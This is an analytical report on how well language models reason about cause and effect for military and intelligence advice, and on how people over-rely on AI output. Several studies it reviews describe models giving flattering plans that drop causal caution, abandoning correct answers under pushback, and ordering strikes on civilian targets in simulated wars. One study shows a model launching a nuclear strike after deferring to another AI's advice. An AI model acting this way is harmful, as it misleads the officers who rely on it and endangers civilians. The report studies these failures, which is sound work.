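| What makes the world difficult | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| One control improves only the reported outcome | 72 | 78 | 72 |
| Only one setting can reach the hidden cause | 65 | 83 | 61 |
| The records leave out some cases selectively | 58 | 56 | 50 |
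| Something that correlates with output looks like a cause | 53 | 61 | 61 |
| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 38 | 56 | 39 |
| Only a middling dose works | 37 | 72 | 61 |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 3 | 61 | 50 |
| Two independent causes | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another, and there is a second cause | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The Opus figures cover 60 worlds of each type. The GPT-6 figures cover only six, with three attempts at each, so GPT-6 Astra's 6% is one success in 18 attempts.

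Almost every attempt at the worlds with two independent causes failed because the models rarely recommended fixes for both. If one cause accounts for 60% of the loss and the other for 40%, a perfect fix for the larger one scores only 0.6. The models may have stopped too early because the first fix brought a visible improvement. When two controls work mainly in combination, neither helps much alone, so there is more reason to keep looking. Both GPT-6 models solved at least half of those worlds. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, and Opus's 3% on the combined controls suggests that finding combinations is also difficult for some models. In three of the subgroup worlds, Opus worked out exactly who should get the treatment but left out the fix for the other cause.

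Chen and colleagues also traced how far each investigation got. In their first runs, the GPT-6 models tested a lever by itself in more than 90% of worlds, and in the helpful direction in almost 90%. But they tried a working fix in at most half of the worlds, usually because they lacked a second control or the right dose. Opus failed at an earlier stage, testing a lever by itself in 59% of worlds and in the helpful direction in only 44%.

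Some of these failures are due to the rules of the test. GPT-6 Astra solved 56% of worlds when it had access to its full history instead of only its notes, up from 41% in its first run. Opus solved 30% with 30 experiments, up from 17% with 15.

Across all the models, only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct causal account. A human reviewer doing the job as intended, who judged every explanation perfectly and rejected any recommendation with a faulty one, would therefore have rejected many working fixes. In the first runs, this reviewer would have rejected more than half of Opus's and almost a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's. These rejections of correct advice add to *r*.

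It may be better for a reviewer to check the record of experiments to see whether the model tried the exact fix it recommends and what happened, since models that had tried a working fix later recommended it 95% of the time. This check would miss cases where a control improves only the reported outcome.

### Why the rankings change when the question names the comparison

Chen and colleagues built a second task, ACED-QUERY, in which the question itself specifies what the model must find. The easier questions ask, for example, whether one variable affects another. Nine of 17 models got at least 96% of these right in at least one set-up. The harder questions ask for a list of all the causes of something, or for a decision such as choosing a treatment that helps without harming a protected group. On these, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 91% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 90%.

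The two GPT-6 models were the best at repairs but scored only 77% on the harder questions. Gemini, which had repaired almost nothing, was among the best on these questions.

This is partly because the tasks require different skills. A question such as "does this treatment reduce that symptom?" specifies the comparison to make. In the repair task, the model has to choose a comparison from about 25 controls, many possible doses and all their combinations. Gemini could evidently interpret an experiment, but it seldom found a fix that worked.

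The set-up also made a large difference to the scores. ACED-QUERY allows only four turns, and the researchers ran each model in several ways. Opus did best in a modular arrangement, which splits planning, analysis and interpretation into separate steps. GPT-6 Astra got only 62% of the easy questions right in that arrangement, against 94% when it worked from a single prompt and could run code. Its grasp of causation presumably did not change between the two, so the rankings depend partly on how well a model performs in a particular arrangement and within a few turns. A military buyer who relied on either ranking alone could easily choose the wrong model.

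### Finding causes in written material

Intelligence analysts work largely from documents. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests causal reasoning on 4,145 written passages, each with three multiple-choice questions. For a passage about a heart patient with a blocked artery, the first question is about a cause stated in the text (what caused the poor blood flow), the second is about an intervention (what would happen if doctors reopened the artery), and the third is about a counterfactual (whether the damage would have been smaller if doctors had found the blockage at the first screening). Each question has five options, so guessing would get about 20% right.

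| | Stated cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier models** | | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| **Smaller open models** | | | |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.3% | 71.5% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0% | 53.5% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.5% | 31.3% | 25.9% |
| **People** | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

The frontier models nearly matched people at finding a stated cause but scored about 18 points lower than people on counterfactuals. The smaller models did worse on all three kinds of question, and the gap was widest on interventions and counterfactuals, so an average across all the models would understate how well the best ones did. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on counterfactuals to 77.5%.

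The human scores are only a rough baseline because they come from five students who answered 100 of the items. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025 and are older than the leading models in ACED. The selection of passages may also have lowered the models' scores. Li and colleagues kept only causes and effects that three language models, including GPT-5, classed as unrelated when they were not given the passage. This prevented models from answering from memory, but it also removed cases where their background knowledge would have helped.

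A reviewer with the passage and enough time could catch many of the errors. In about half of its wrong answers to counterfactual questions, the fast model Gemini 3 Flash chose a statement that the passage didn't support. Only 7% of its wrong answers to these questions reversed cause and effect.

In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) tested how much models rely on familiar words by replacing the names in CLadder questions with placeholders. "Smoking" became X1 and "cancer" became X2, while the numbers stayed the same. On intervention questions, the average score fell from 61.8% to 54.2% for five small models, and from 64.2% to 57.5% for nine large models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Hermes families. Scores barely fell on questions that had used nonsense words from the start. The drop was largest on familiar subjects, at 21 points for vaccines and 12 for smoking, as one would expect if the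 models were partly answering from memory.

Yu and Zhou tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so their results do not apply directly to the leading models in ACED. They also made most models answer in a single word, without writing out their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, lost only 3.2 points. Some of the replacements also introduced errors into the questions. One published example gives probabilities for X3 and then asks about X2, although both stand for freckles, so causal reasoning could not produce the answer. Yu and Zhou consider the awkward wording too minor to explain their results. That is plausible given the pattern across subjects, but the true effect may be smaller than they report.

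Testing only for accuracy can also miss inconsistency. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) had small open models change a premise in a problem and then change it back. More accurate models were not necessarily better at returning to their original answer.

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the questions closest to strategic analysis. It tested frontier models on 220 open-ended what-if questions about science, technology, history and society. GPT-5.5 scored 64.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.1%, based on whether their answers properly supported each causal step and covered the important mechanisms. On support for causal steps alone, GPT-5.5 got 73% for scientific and technical questions but only 57% for historical and social ones, which are more like the questions intelligence agencies have to answer. The scores measure how well the models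 argue, since nobody knows what would really have happened. GPT-5.4 graded the answers and may have favoured those from its own family of models.

### From simulated worlds to intelligence work

ACED may make models look worse at diagnosis than they would be in practice. Chen and colleagues assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so knowing about greenhouses doesn't help a model repair one. A real grower would have some idea of which settings to suspect, and an analyst may know which militia controls a road and who pays it. A model with the same knowledge could rule out many explanations before testing anything. Chen and colleagues suggest adding worlds where such knowledge narrows the search.

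A model's knowledge can also lead it to the wrong cause. If a model relies on familiar associations, as *Caliper* suggests some do, it might explain an unfamiliar enemy's behaviour with the explanation that news reports usually give for similar behaviour in other wars. None of these benchmarks measures how often that happens.

In another respect, ACED is much easier than intelligence work. The models it tested could change one setting on 400 fresh units and see the result, whereas analysts can rarely run experiments and usually have a single war to observe. Chen and colleagues did not try the repair task without experiments. When they cut the number of experiments from 15 to 8, the share of worlds that Opus repaired fell from 39% to 26%, though this drop could be due to chance. With no experiments, models would probably do even worse, and so would people.

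Some military decisions allow experiments. A maintenance unit can try a new procedure on half its vehicles, and a commander could randomly choose which dangerous districts to patrol. But militants may move to the districts without patrols or plant false reports. The systems in ACED do not change over time or try to deceive anyone.

How an officer words a question could also matter. "Why are attacks increasing?" resembles the repair task, and the true answer may well involve two independent causes. "Do patrols reduce attacks in dangerous districts?" names the comparison, and strong models did very well on questions of that kind in ACED, but there they could request experimental data. A precise question does not make up for missing data.

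*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) found that older models under pressure gave up right answers at a rate of 30.1% on causal questions, compared with 2.1% on mathematical ones. An officer who pushes back to test a sound recommendation could therefore end up with a worse one.

The models have not been compared with analysts. Chen and colleagues compared them only with scripts, so GPT-6 Astra's 43% could be better or worse than an experienced analyst would achieve under the same rules. Students outperformed the models in *METER*, but they were answering questions about short passages that contained the evidence they needed. To find out whether a model would improve on an analyst's causal judgements, researchers would have to give both the same file of incomplete reports about a case whose cause was later established.

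## How models handle cause and effect when asked for advice

In a benchmark such as ACED, the task is obviously to find a cause. Officers usually want something else, such as a plan or a briefing, and the causal claim behind the plan may never come up. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, a June 2026 working paper by Hiroshi Okumura of the Mitsubishi Research Institute, tests whether models stay careful about causes when the request changes from analysis to advice.

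### Six business questions in two versions

Okumura wrote six scenarios about companies that had adopted generative AI, each containing a correlation that does not establish a cause. In one, report-writing at a consulting firm took 40% less time after consultants got AI tools, but the firm may have improved its workflow at the same time. In another, departments with AI agents held fewer meetings, perhaps because departments that wanted fewer meetings chose to adopt the agents.

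The academic version of each question describes the evidence and asks whether it shows that AI caused the change. The advice version asks for practical help, such as how to win approval from an investment committee. In May 2026, four models answered both versions of all six questions ten times each, for a total of 480 answers.

Another copy of Claude Opus 4.7, one of the tested models, scored every answer from 0 to 3. An answer got 0 if it treated the correlation as causal without reservation, and 1 if it had only a vague warning such as "please consider carefully". It got 2 if it named a specific alternative explanation, such as a confounder, and 3 if it also explained the limits of the evidence, such as the need for a control group. Okumura counted scores of 2 and 3 as causal caution. The table gives the number of cautious answers out of 60.

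| Model | Academic question | Request for advice | Advice, after a prompt to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60 | 11 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 10 | 56 |
| GPT 5.5 | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 4 | 44 |

The last column comes from a second round with fresh answers, of which only 4 to 11 per model were cautious before the prompt.

The models could clearly recognise a confounder, since they did so in 92% to 100% of their academic answers, but they did so in only 7% to 18% of their advice. Okumura concludes that asking for advice makes models less likely to express caution, and suggests that models trained to be helpful give users the plan they seem to want. The experiment recorded only what the models wrote, so it cannot confirm that explanation.

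### What the advice prompts left out

The paper's main text states that both versions contained the same statistics, but the prompts in its appendix show that the advice version left out the evidence in five of the six scenarios. For example, the academic question about staffing includes a correlation of 0.61 between companies' spending on AI and their job cuts. The advice version has no data, only a statement that a company wants to propose AI as a way to cut staff and a question about how to structure the argument. Okumura explains that the omission was deliberate because the evidence was background to both versions. But each trial began in a new session, so a model given the advice version did not have the evidence.

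The report-writing scenario kept its 40% figure in the advice version, and the models were cautious in 34 of 40 answers. Gemini gave the other six. The remaining five scenarios gave the models no correlation to be cautious about, and they were cautious in 1 of 200 answers. Those five scenarios account for almost all of the drop in caution.

The result still matters for military users. A proposal to cut staff by adopting AI assumes that AI would make the staff unnecessary. A good adviser might ask how the company knows this, but the models' responses almost never included that question. An officer who requests a plan to reduce attacks by withdrawing patrols similarly assumes that withdrawing them would reduce attacks, and a model might well draft the plan without questioning that assumption.

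It is less clear how the models would respond if the officer also supplied the misleading totals for patrolled and unpatrolled districts. The one advice prompt that included a figure also asked the most open question, "How should we judge this?", so either the figure or the wording could explain the models' caution. To separate the two, researchers would have to test one prompt that gives the figures and demands a plan, and another that asks the open question without figures.

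### One sentence asking the model to reconsider

In the second round, Okumura followed each piece of advice with one sentence: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." Of the answers that had lacked caution, 71% of Gemini's and 92% to 100% of the other models' now named a specific problem. The sentence does not mention confounders or reverse causation, so the models had to supply these themselves. This is good evidence that they were already able to identify such problems but had not done so. "Suppressed" may be too strong a word, because a model might simply not discuss causes until someone raises the subject.

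A headquarters could easily have its software add the sentence to every request, so that nobody had to remember it. In the patrol example, the model might then point out the confounder. But the score only measures whether an answer named a problem. A model could point out the confounder and still recommend pulling the patrols back, and Okumura did not measure how often the recommendation changed.

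The right response to all six scenarios was to withhold judgement, so a model that gave the same warnings about every correlation would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore cannot show how often the extra sentence would make a model abandon a sound causal conclusion. That risk is real, since Chang and Geng found that older models often abandoned correct answers to causal questions under pressure. A prompt that makes bad advice easier to spot could also lead reviewers to reject more good advice.

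The project's small size also limits its findings. Okumura worked alone, wrote all the prompts in Japanese and covered one subject, the adoption of AI by companies. The 60 answers per model in each condition are repeated responses to six questions, so they are better evidence about those questions than about advice in general. Okumura scored 50 of Opus's advice answers without seeing the automatic scores and agreed with 90% of those scores, but did not check the other models or the academic answers this way. Favouritism by the judge is unlikely to explain the main result, though, because all four models showed the same drop.

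### Officers and models on ten battles

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis, January 2026) compared models with military officers on questions about cause and effect, using the same ten battle scenarios for both groups. The models were OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, all from the first half of 2025. The six officers were two newly commissioned second lieutenants, two captains with about 15 years of service and two colonels with more than 32.

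The researchers first removed anything that might let a model recall a battle from its training. The German counter-attack at Salerno in 1943 became "Operation Granite Passage", the two armies became Side A and Side B, and a Sherman became a "medium tank". When asked to name the ten battles, the models got all of them wrong.

Each participant then answered a series of questions in which they assessed both sides, proposed opening moves, set out a debate among advisers, adapted the plan to a surprise such as a supply failure, and traced the causes of the result. The researchers had listed about 30 facts per scenario, including outcomes, key decisions and knock-on effects. Two military officers marked each fact as present or absent without knowing whether a person or a model had written the answer, and a third expert settled disagreements. The two markers agreed on 91% of the marks. They scored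 90 sets of answers, 30 from models and 60 from officers.

The final measure, F1, combines precision (*P*), the share of an answer's scored statements that were right, with recall (*R*), the share of the listed facts that it included:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

| Participant | F1 |
|---|---|
| Best officer (a captain) | 0.893 |
| Colonels, average | 0.879 |
| Captains, average | 0.877 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.874 |
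| o3 | 0.865 |
| Second lieutenants, average | 0.848 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.806 |

The best models scored between the junior and senior officers, but the study had only six officers and no significance tests, so the small gaps mean little. Doumanas and colleagues also judged the reasoning and found that Claude was better than the officers at tracing political and legal consequences, while the officers better understood terrain and what troops could do.

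Claude's precision was 0.92, or roughly two false statements and 25 true ones per scenario. Nobody tested whether an officer reading Claude's analysis would have found the false ones. Claude took about 56 seconds per scenario and the second lieutenants took about two hours and forty minutes, so a reviewer who redid the analysis to check it would use up all the time the model had saved.

The scores may not measure causal reasoning. Some of the listed facts concern terrain, logistics and the timing of reinforcements, which the scenarios described, so participants could probably earn credit by repeating what they had read. Every participant also picked the right winner in all ten battles, which suggests that the outcomes were easy to guess. The scenarios came from a company that sells wargaming miniatures, and some of the battles never happened, such as a clash between NATO and the Warsaw Pact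 in northern Germany in 1977. A high score for that battle can only show agreement with a list of facts drawn from a game.

Another problem is that each model attempted every scenario five times, but the researchers scored only the fifth attempt. They write that they had decided this in advance, but also that they chose the fifth because its reasoning was the most complete. Every attempt began in a fresh session, so there is no obvious reason for the fifth to be better than the first. If they picked it after seeing the results, the scores overstate the models' performance.

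### The Army War College games

The US Army War College has tried language models with staff officers during planning games. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports, without giving error rates, that the models could not calculate reliably or reason properly about geography. They also lost track of earlier material once it no longer fitted in their context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. These faults are serious in a planning tool because a wrong distance or a forgotten order can cause a plan to move a brigade to fail.

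Wilcox and Metcalf describe one game, on 18 July 2025, in which a team planning for US Army Pacific used Donovan, Scale AI's chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The organisers had at first discouraged the team from using it because of problems in earlier trials. When they allowed it, the team immediately asked for a plan. Donovan's proposal looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players took thirty minutes to notice. Even then, one of them defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

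A trained team caught the error after half an hour. A team without Donovan might have avoided the bad plan, or it might have made a similar mistake of its own.

Wilcox and Metcalf also argue that generative AI cannot perform abduction, which they describe as drawing inferences about a problem that has no precedent. Their evidence is an exercise on 1 July 2025 in which Army strategists planned a response to a Chinese cyberattack. Donovan never brought up Taiwan, which the facilitator thought important. But the scenario didn't mention Taiwan either, and the students also left it out. If the omission shows that the model cannot reason about new problems, it shows the same about the students. (Donovan's first recommendation in that exercise was also much more aggressive than the policy the students settled on.)

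Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and it is also old, since it comes from GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024. The 2026 models in ACED could write code to do their calculations, and the best of them often found causes that they could not have remembered from training. The unqualified claim that such models cannot handle new problems therefore no longer holds. The game's finding about people may hold for longer, since people would presumably defer to a better model's mistakes just as easily.

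### Plans that nobody can prove right in advance

In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, Denzel (2026) argues that the most important decisions in a military campaign, which combines battles and other actions to achieve a strategic aim, depend on uncertain causes because objectives compete and the enemy adapts. Such judgements "cannot be proven correct in advance". A planner can only say that a campaign is plausible if certain assumptions hold. More data or analysis will not change that, so the objection would apply even to a model that calculated perfectly.

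Human planners face the same limit. A general's theory of how a blockade will change an enemy's behaviour is no easier to prove than a model's, and Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, accepts that the limit applies whatever tools a staff uses. This part of the argument therefore shows that a reviewer has no right answer to compare the advice with, whether a person or a model wrote it, but not that models give bad advice.

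The outcome of a campaign is weak evidence of how good its planner is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good planner's campaigns succeed 60% of the time and a poor planner's 40%. A commander who starts out undecided about a planner should be only 60% confident that the planner is good after one success. To become 95% confident, the commander would need to see eight more successes than failures. Even with a good planner, that would take nearly 40 campaigns on average, more than any army fights before it replaces its software.

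Some parts of a plan are easier to score, such as the assumption that a port will reopen within ten days or that a militia will stay neutral. If planners and models both gave a probability for each assumption, a staff could compare the forecasts with events and learn within months which source was more reliable. Other parts don't depend on how the war unfolds and can be checked immediately. The plan in the War College game, for example, failed because it needed resources the team did not have.

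Denzel also argues that a commander must choose which objective matters most and which risks are acceptable, and that no evidence can settle these choices. A model cannot be wrong about them the way a chatbot was wrong about a ship's cargo, but it can produce a plan so balanced that nobody notices a choice has yet to be made.

At US Forces Japan, planners used a Claude Sonnet model inside the Maven system to help define their headquarters' purpose. The headquarters prepares forces, manages an alliance and carries out policy, under different authorities. The model kept producing tidy frameworks, each of which played down one of these roles in favour of another. Because producing a new framework took almost no effort, the planners generated several and examined where each one failed. They eventually advised the commander to accept three distinct roles and stop trying to fit them into one. By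 Denzel's account, review worked well there. But the reviewers knew their headquarters thoroughly and had time to compare versions, and nobody recorded how they would have done without the model.

Denzel's argument does count against models in one respect, which is that their plans take little effort to produce. When a staff had to write every plan by hand, the work forced them to dwell on the difficult parts, so a coherent plan was some evidence of careful thought. A model can write an equally coherent plan in a minute. Readers who still treat coherence as a sign of careful thought will trust it too much, much as readers trusted the standard format of the false report about the Chinese ship. The author of a plan also usually knows which assumptions are shaky, while a reviewer who receives the plan from a model has to find them.

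### Leanings that a single answer does not show

A large number of answers can reveal a pattern even when no single answer can be called wrong. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of CSIS and Scale AI, tested seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios, expanded to 66,473 questions by swapping the countries involved. In one scenario, a country has declared a border treaty void and must either accept the existing border or quickly send troops into the disputed area. The same text appears with China and Russia, India and Pakistan, or the United States and Mexico.

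CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* reports that when the only choices were to use force or not, three models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B) recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. France also got more escalatory advice than Russia or China. When a third option was available, Llama 3.1 8B chose force about 26 percentage points more often than the larger Llama model.

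The benchmark has no right answers, so it cannot show whether the advice to the United States was too aggressive or the advice to China too mild. Some differences in the advice may be reasonable, since countries have different armed forces and enemies. But the pattern mostly held when Jensen and colleagues kept only the scenarios that all five countries shared. An American officer who asks for advice on a border dispute gets one defensible answer and has no reason to ask what the model would have told Russia, so the officer would never see the difference.

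These results are also dated. The researchers tested the commercial models in December 2024, and the conference version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), added only DeepSeek V3. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* describes a dashboard to which the think tank adds newer models, but neither paper includes any from 2026. The 2024 models differed so much from one another that current ones could score quite differently.

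Leanings can also develop over a long exchange. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated air conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each, a single model played six countries for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per country per turn. Llama ordered at least one strike on a purely civilian target, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, in two-thirds of its simulations. GPT-4o did so in about a third and Gemini in a sixth.

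The models acted as governments rather than advising one, and Drinkall had no human players to compare them with. Half of the 30 actions on the menu were military strikes, which may also have encouraged violence. The comparison between models is more informative than the absolute rates.

A reviewer would probably notice an order to bomb a hospital, but a gradual change is harder to see. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate how many civilians would die in a strike on each type of civilian or dual-use target, such as a power station or railway station. The average estimate per strike rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. An officer who approved each turn's strikes by comparing them with the previous turn's could have accepted the whole increase without seeing a large step.

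## People who follow wrong answers: chatbot puzzles and a simulated missile warning

The team that nearly lost its planning game by trusting Donovan took half an hour to notice a bad plan. One game cannot show how often people accept bad advice, because nobody controlled when the advice would be bad. In an experiment, researchers choose when to give bad advice, so they can count how many people notice it.

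### Puzzles with a chatbot that was wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a paper from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, reports three experiments on how 1,372 people used answers from a language model. Each participant, in a laboratory or online, tried to solve seven short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

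Participants with access to the chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, could consult it as much as they liked or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, always with a short explanation.

The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people, 238 of whom could use the chatbot. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, following 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer followed it 73.2% of the time. Press accounts give this figure as "three quarters". People corrected the wrong answer 19.7% of the time, and in the remaining cases they rejected it but gave another wrong answer.

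Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They describe it as broader than automation bias because the person stops deliberating altogether. But they measured whether people's answers matched the chatbot's, not how hard people thought. Someone who had already settled on 10 cents and then read the same figure from the chatbot would count as surrendering, even though the chatbot hadn't changed their answer.

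The data allow a rough estimate of how often the chatbot changed whether people solved a puzzle. Participants without it solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Participants with it solved 31.5% of the puzzles on which it was set to be wrong, a drop of 14.3 percentage points, though they consulted it on only 52.8% of those puzzles. If it affected only the people who consulted it, every 100 consultations that produced a wrong answer caused about 27 additional errors (14.3 / 0.528). Participants gave the chatbot's answer after roughly 80 of those 100 consultations, but in most of those cases they would have got the puzzle wrong anyway. By the same method, every 100 consultations that produced a right answer led to about 46 additional correct solutions.

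Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reports that users rely on the AI "even when they know it's wrong", which the experiments did not test. The results on confidence suggest the opposite, since people with the chatbot were more sure of their answers. In the first experiment, they rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it, and the rating did not fall significantly when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

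### Gains, time limits and payment

The second experiment had 485 participants, some of whom had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The third had 450, some of whom received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. The last two columns of the table cover only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.

| | Solved without chatbot | Solved with chatbot | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
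|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 51% | 93% | 80% |
| Second, no time limit | 47% | 52% | 80% | 75% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 33% | 39% | 67% | 72% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42% | 50% | 88% | 80% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64% | 63% | 92% | 58% |

In four of the five rows, people did better with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than with no chatbot. The puzzles are hard for most people, so the right answers helped more than the wrong ones hurt. If people in the first experiment had behaved the same way regardless of the chatbot's accuracy, a chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time would have improved their results.

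If the chatbot were right 90% of the time, people who behaved the same way would answer about 67% of puzzles correctly, while copying every answer would give 90%. Much of that shortfall comes from puzzles on which people never asked the chatbot. Even when they asked, they accepted 80% of wrong answers (*f*) and rejected 7% of right ones (*r*). At those rates, their judgement would lead to fewer errors than automatic acceptance only if the chatbot were wrong more than about 27% of the time. The true threshold is a little higher, because some people who rejected a wrong answer did not have the right one to replace it.

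The time limit lowered accuracy with and without the chatbot. People under time pressure followed wrong answers about as often as before, but they followed fewer right ones. Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as an error, which may explain part of that drop. In the pooled data, people with 30 seconds corrected only 6% of the wrong answers they received, about 12 percentage points less than without the limit. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to answer a harder question.

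Payment with feedback raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 20% to 42%, and they rejected slightly fewer right ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart. By the same calculation as before, their judgement would now reduce errors if the chatbot was wrong more than 16% of the time, down from 38%. But the paid participants were also much better at solving puzzles alone, and the unreliable chatbot no longer improved their results.

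Shaw and Nave combined payment and feedback in one condition, so nobody can tell which of the two helped. The difference matters for intelligence work because an agency can reward accuracy, but an analyst may wait months to learn whether a report was right, or never find out.

People who scored higher on a short reasoning test followed fewer wrong answers, and those who said they trusted AI followed more. These correlations do not show that lowering an officer's trust in AI would make the officer better at judging it.

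The puzzles differ from military review in ways that could raise or lower the rate at which people follow wrong answers. Anyone can check the price of a ball with simple arithmetic, whereas the recipients of the report on the Chinese ship may not have had access to the intercepts. On the other hand, participants risked nothing by being wrong, and nobody had made them responsible for checking the chatbot. The chatbot's error rate was also artificially high. Current models rarely fail such puzzles, and people who see few errors may check less.

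Other tasks have produced much less over-reliance. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people who answered questions with an AI system were misled by it on 1.7% of opportunities and missed useful help on 3.9%. Those figures are not directly comparable with the 73%, which covers only cases where the person had asked the chatbot and it was wrong. They do show that missing useful help can be a larger problem than following bad advice. The paper also cites a systematic review that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance across many kinds of AI aid.

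### A false warning of nuclear attack

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would not begin with so few and correctly reported a malfunction. The system contained no language model, but Petrov had a reviewer's task of deciding whether a machine's alarm fit the other evidence.

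In a similar experiment for an undergraduate thesis, 113 people each read about five invented crises between the United States and North Korea, with 25 warning indicators such as a sudden silence in enemy communications. They had one minute and 45 seconds per crisis to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, but whose content the researcher controlled.

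After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One group saw an AI that was reliable all four times, while another saw it fail once by giving an absurdly high risk for a calm situation. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked reassuring, but the AI put the chance of attack at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

| Group | Launched a strike in the fifth crisis |
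|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had always been reliable | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% |

A reliable record therefore more than tripled the rate at which people launched an unjustified nuclear strike. However, the groups were small, and the percentages correspond to 3 of 34 people, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44. The difference between the first two groups is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* is about 0.03 on an exact test), but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 40 percentage points. If two of the eleven who launched had decided otherwise, the difference would no longer be statistically significant by the usual standard.

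More than two-thirds of the people with the reliable AI rejected its advice, a much better record than in the puzzles. The stakes in the story may have made them careful. They also had the indicators in front of them, whereas puzzle-solvers had to work out the answer themselves to check the chatbot. The experiment did not isolate the effect of either factor.

The fifth crisis also does not show whether the AI was useful overall, because all of its advice in that crisis was wrong. The result measures how often people accept bad advice, but not how often they reject good advice. People who had seen the AI fail once launched about as rarely as people who had no AI. They may have been relying on the AI appropriately, or they might have ignored a correct warning just as readily. No group received the same assessment from a human expert, so the people who launched may have been deferring to apparent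 expertise rather than to a machine in particular.

Most participants were young, 68% reported no significant relevant expertise, and 9% had some connection to the military. Real warning officers have training, procedures and colleagues, and they would probably be far more reluctant to recommend a nuclear strike. But they may also have had years of good experience with a system, whereas these participants had four short exercises, and trust built over years could be harder to weaken.

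The researcher also put two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in the participants' role, running each model ten times in each of the three conditions. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With the reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 did not cite the AI's advice as a reason and wrote that the warning data themselves looked dangerous. Both models are long obsolete, and these results leave open whether a current model assigned to check another would also defer to it.

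A third simulation used a robot, not a language model. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, people identified targets as enemies or civilian allies and then heard the robot's opinion, which was random. Their accuracy fell by about 20%. They were more willing to change a target from enemy to civilian, which would spare it, than from civilian to enemy.

### Whether fluent prose makes people accept more

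Shaw and Nave suggest that people treat fluent, confident answers as authoritative and therefore scrutinise them less. This is plausible, but their experiments cannot confirm it because the chatbot explained every answer equally fluently. Researchers can measure the effect of an explanation only by withholding it from some people.

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), participants judged news headlines or trivia statements. Some saw only the AI's verdict of true or false, while others also saw a reason for it. Deceptive explanations were more convincing than honest ones and could strengthen people's belief in false claims. A false verdict with a reason is therefore more dangerous than a false verdict alone, at least for members of the public reading headlines.

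Explanations can also help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites research on disinformation in which written explanations made non-experts more accurate but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people moved towards a language model's guess, but less so when the guess was wrong. In those cases, people who had also read the model's arguments for both possible answers were more accurate than those who had not, although this came from an exploratory analysis. These arguments were presumably as fluent as the explanations in the disinformation research, so what a text argues for may matter as much as how well it reads.

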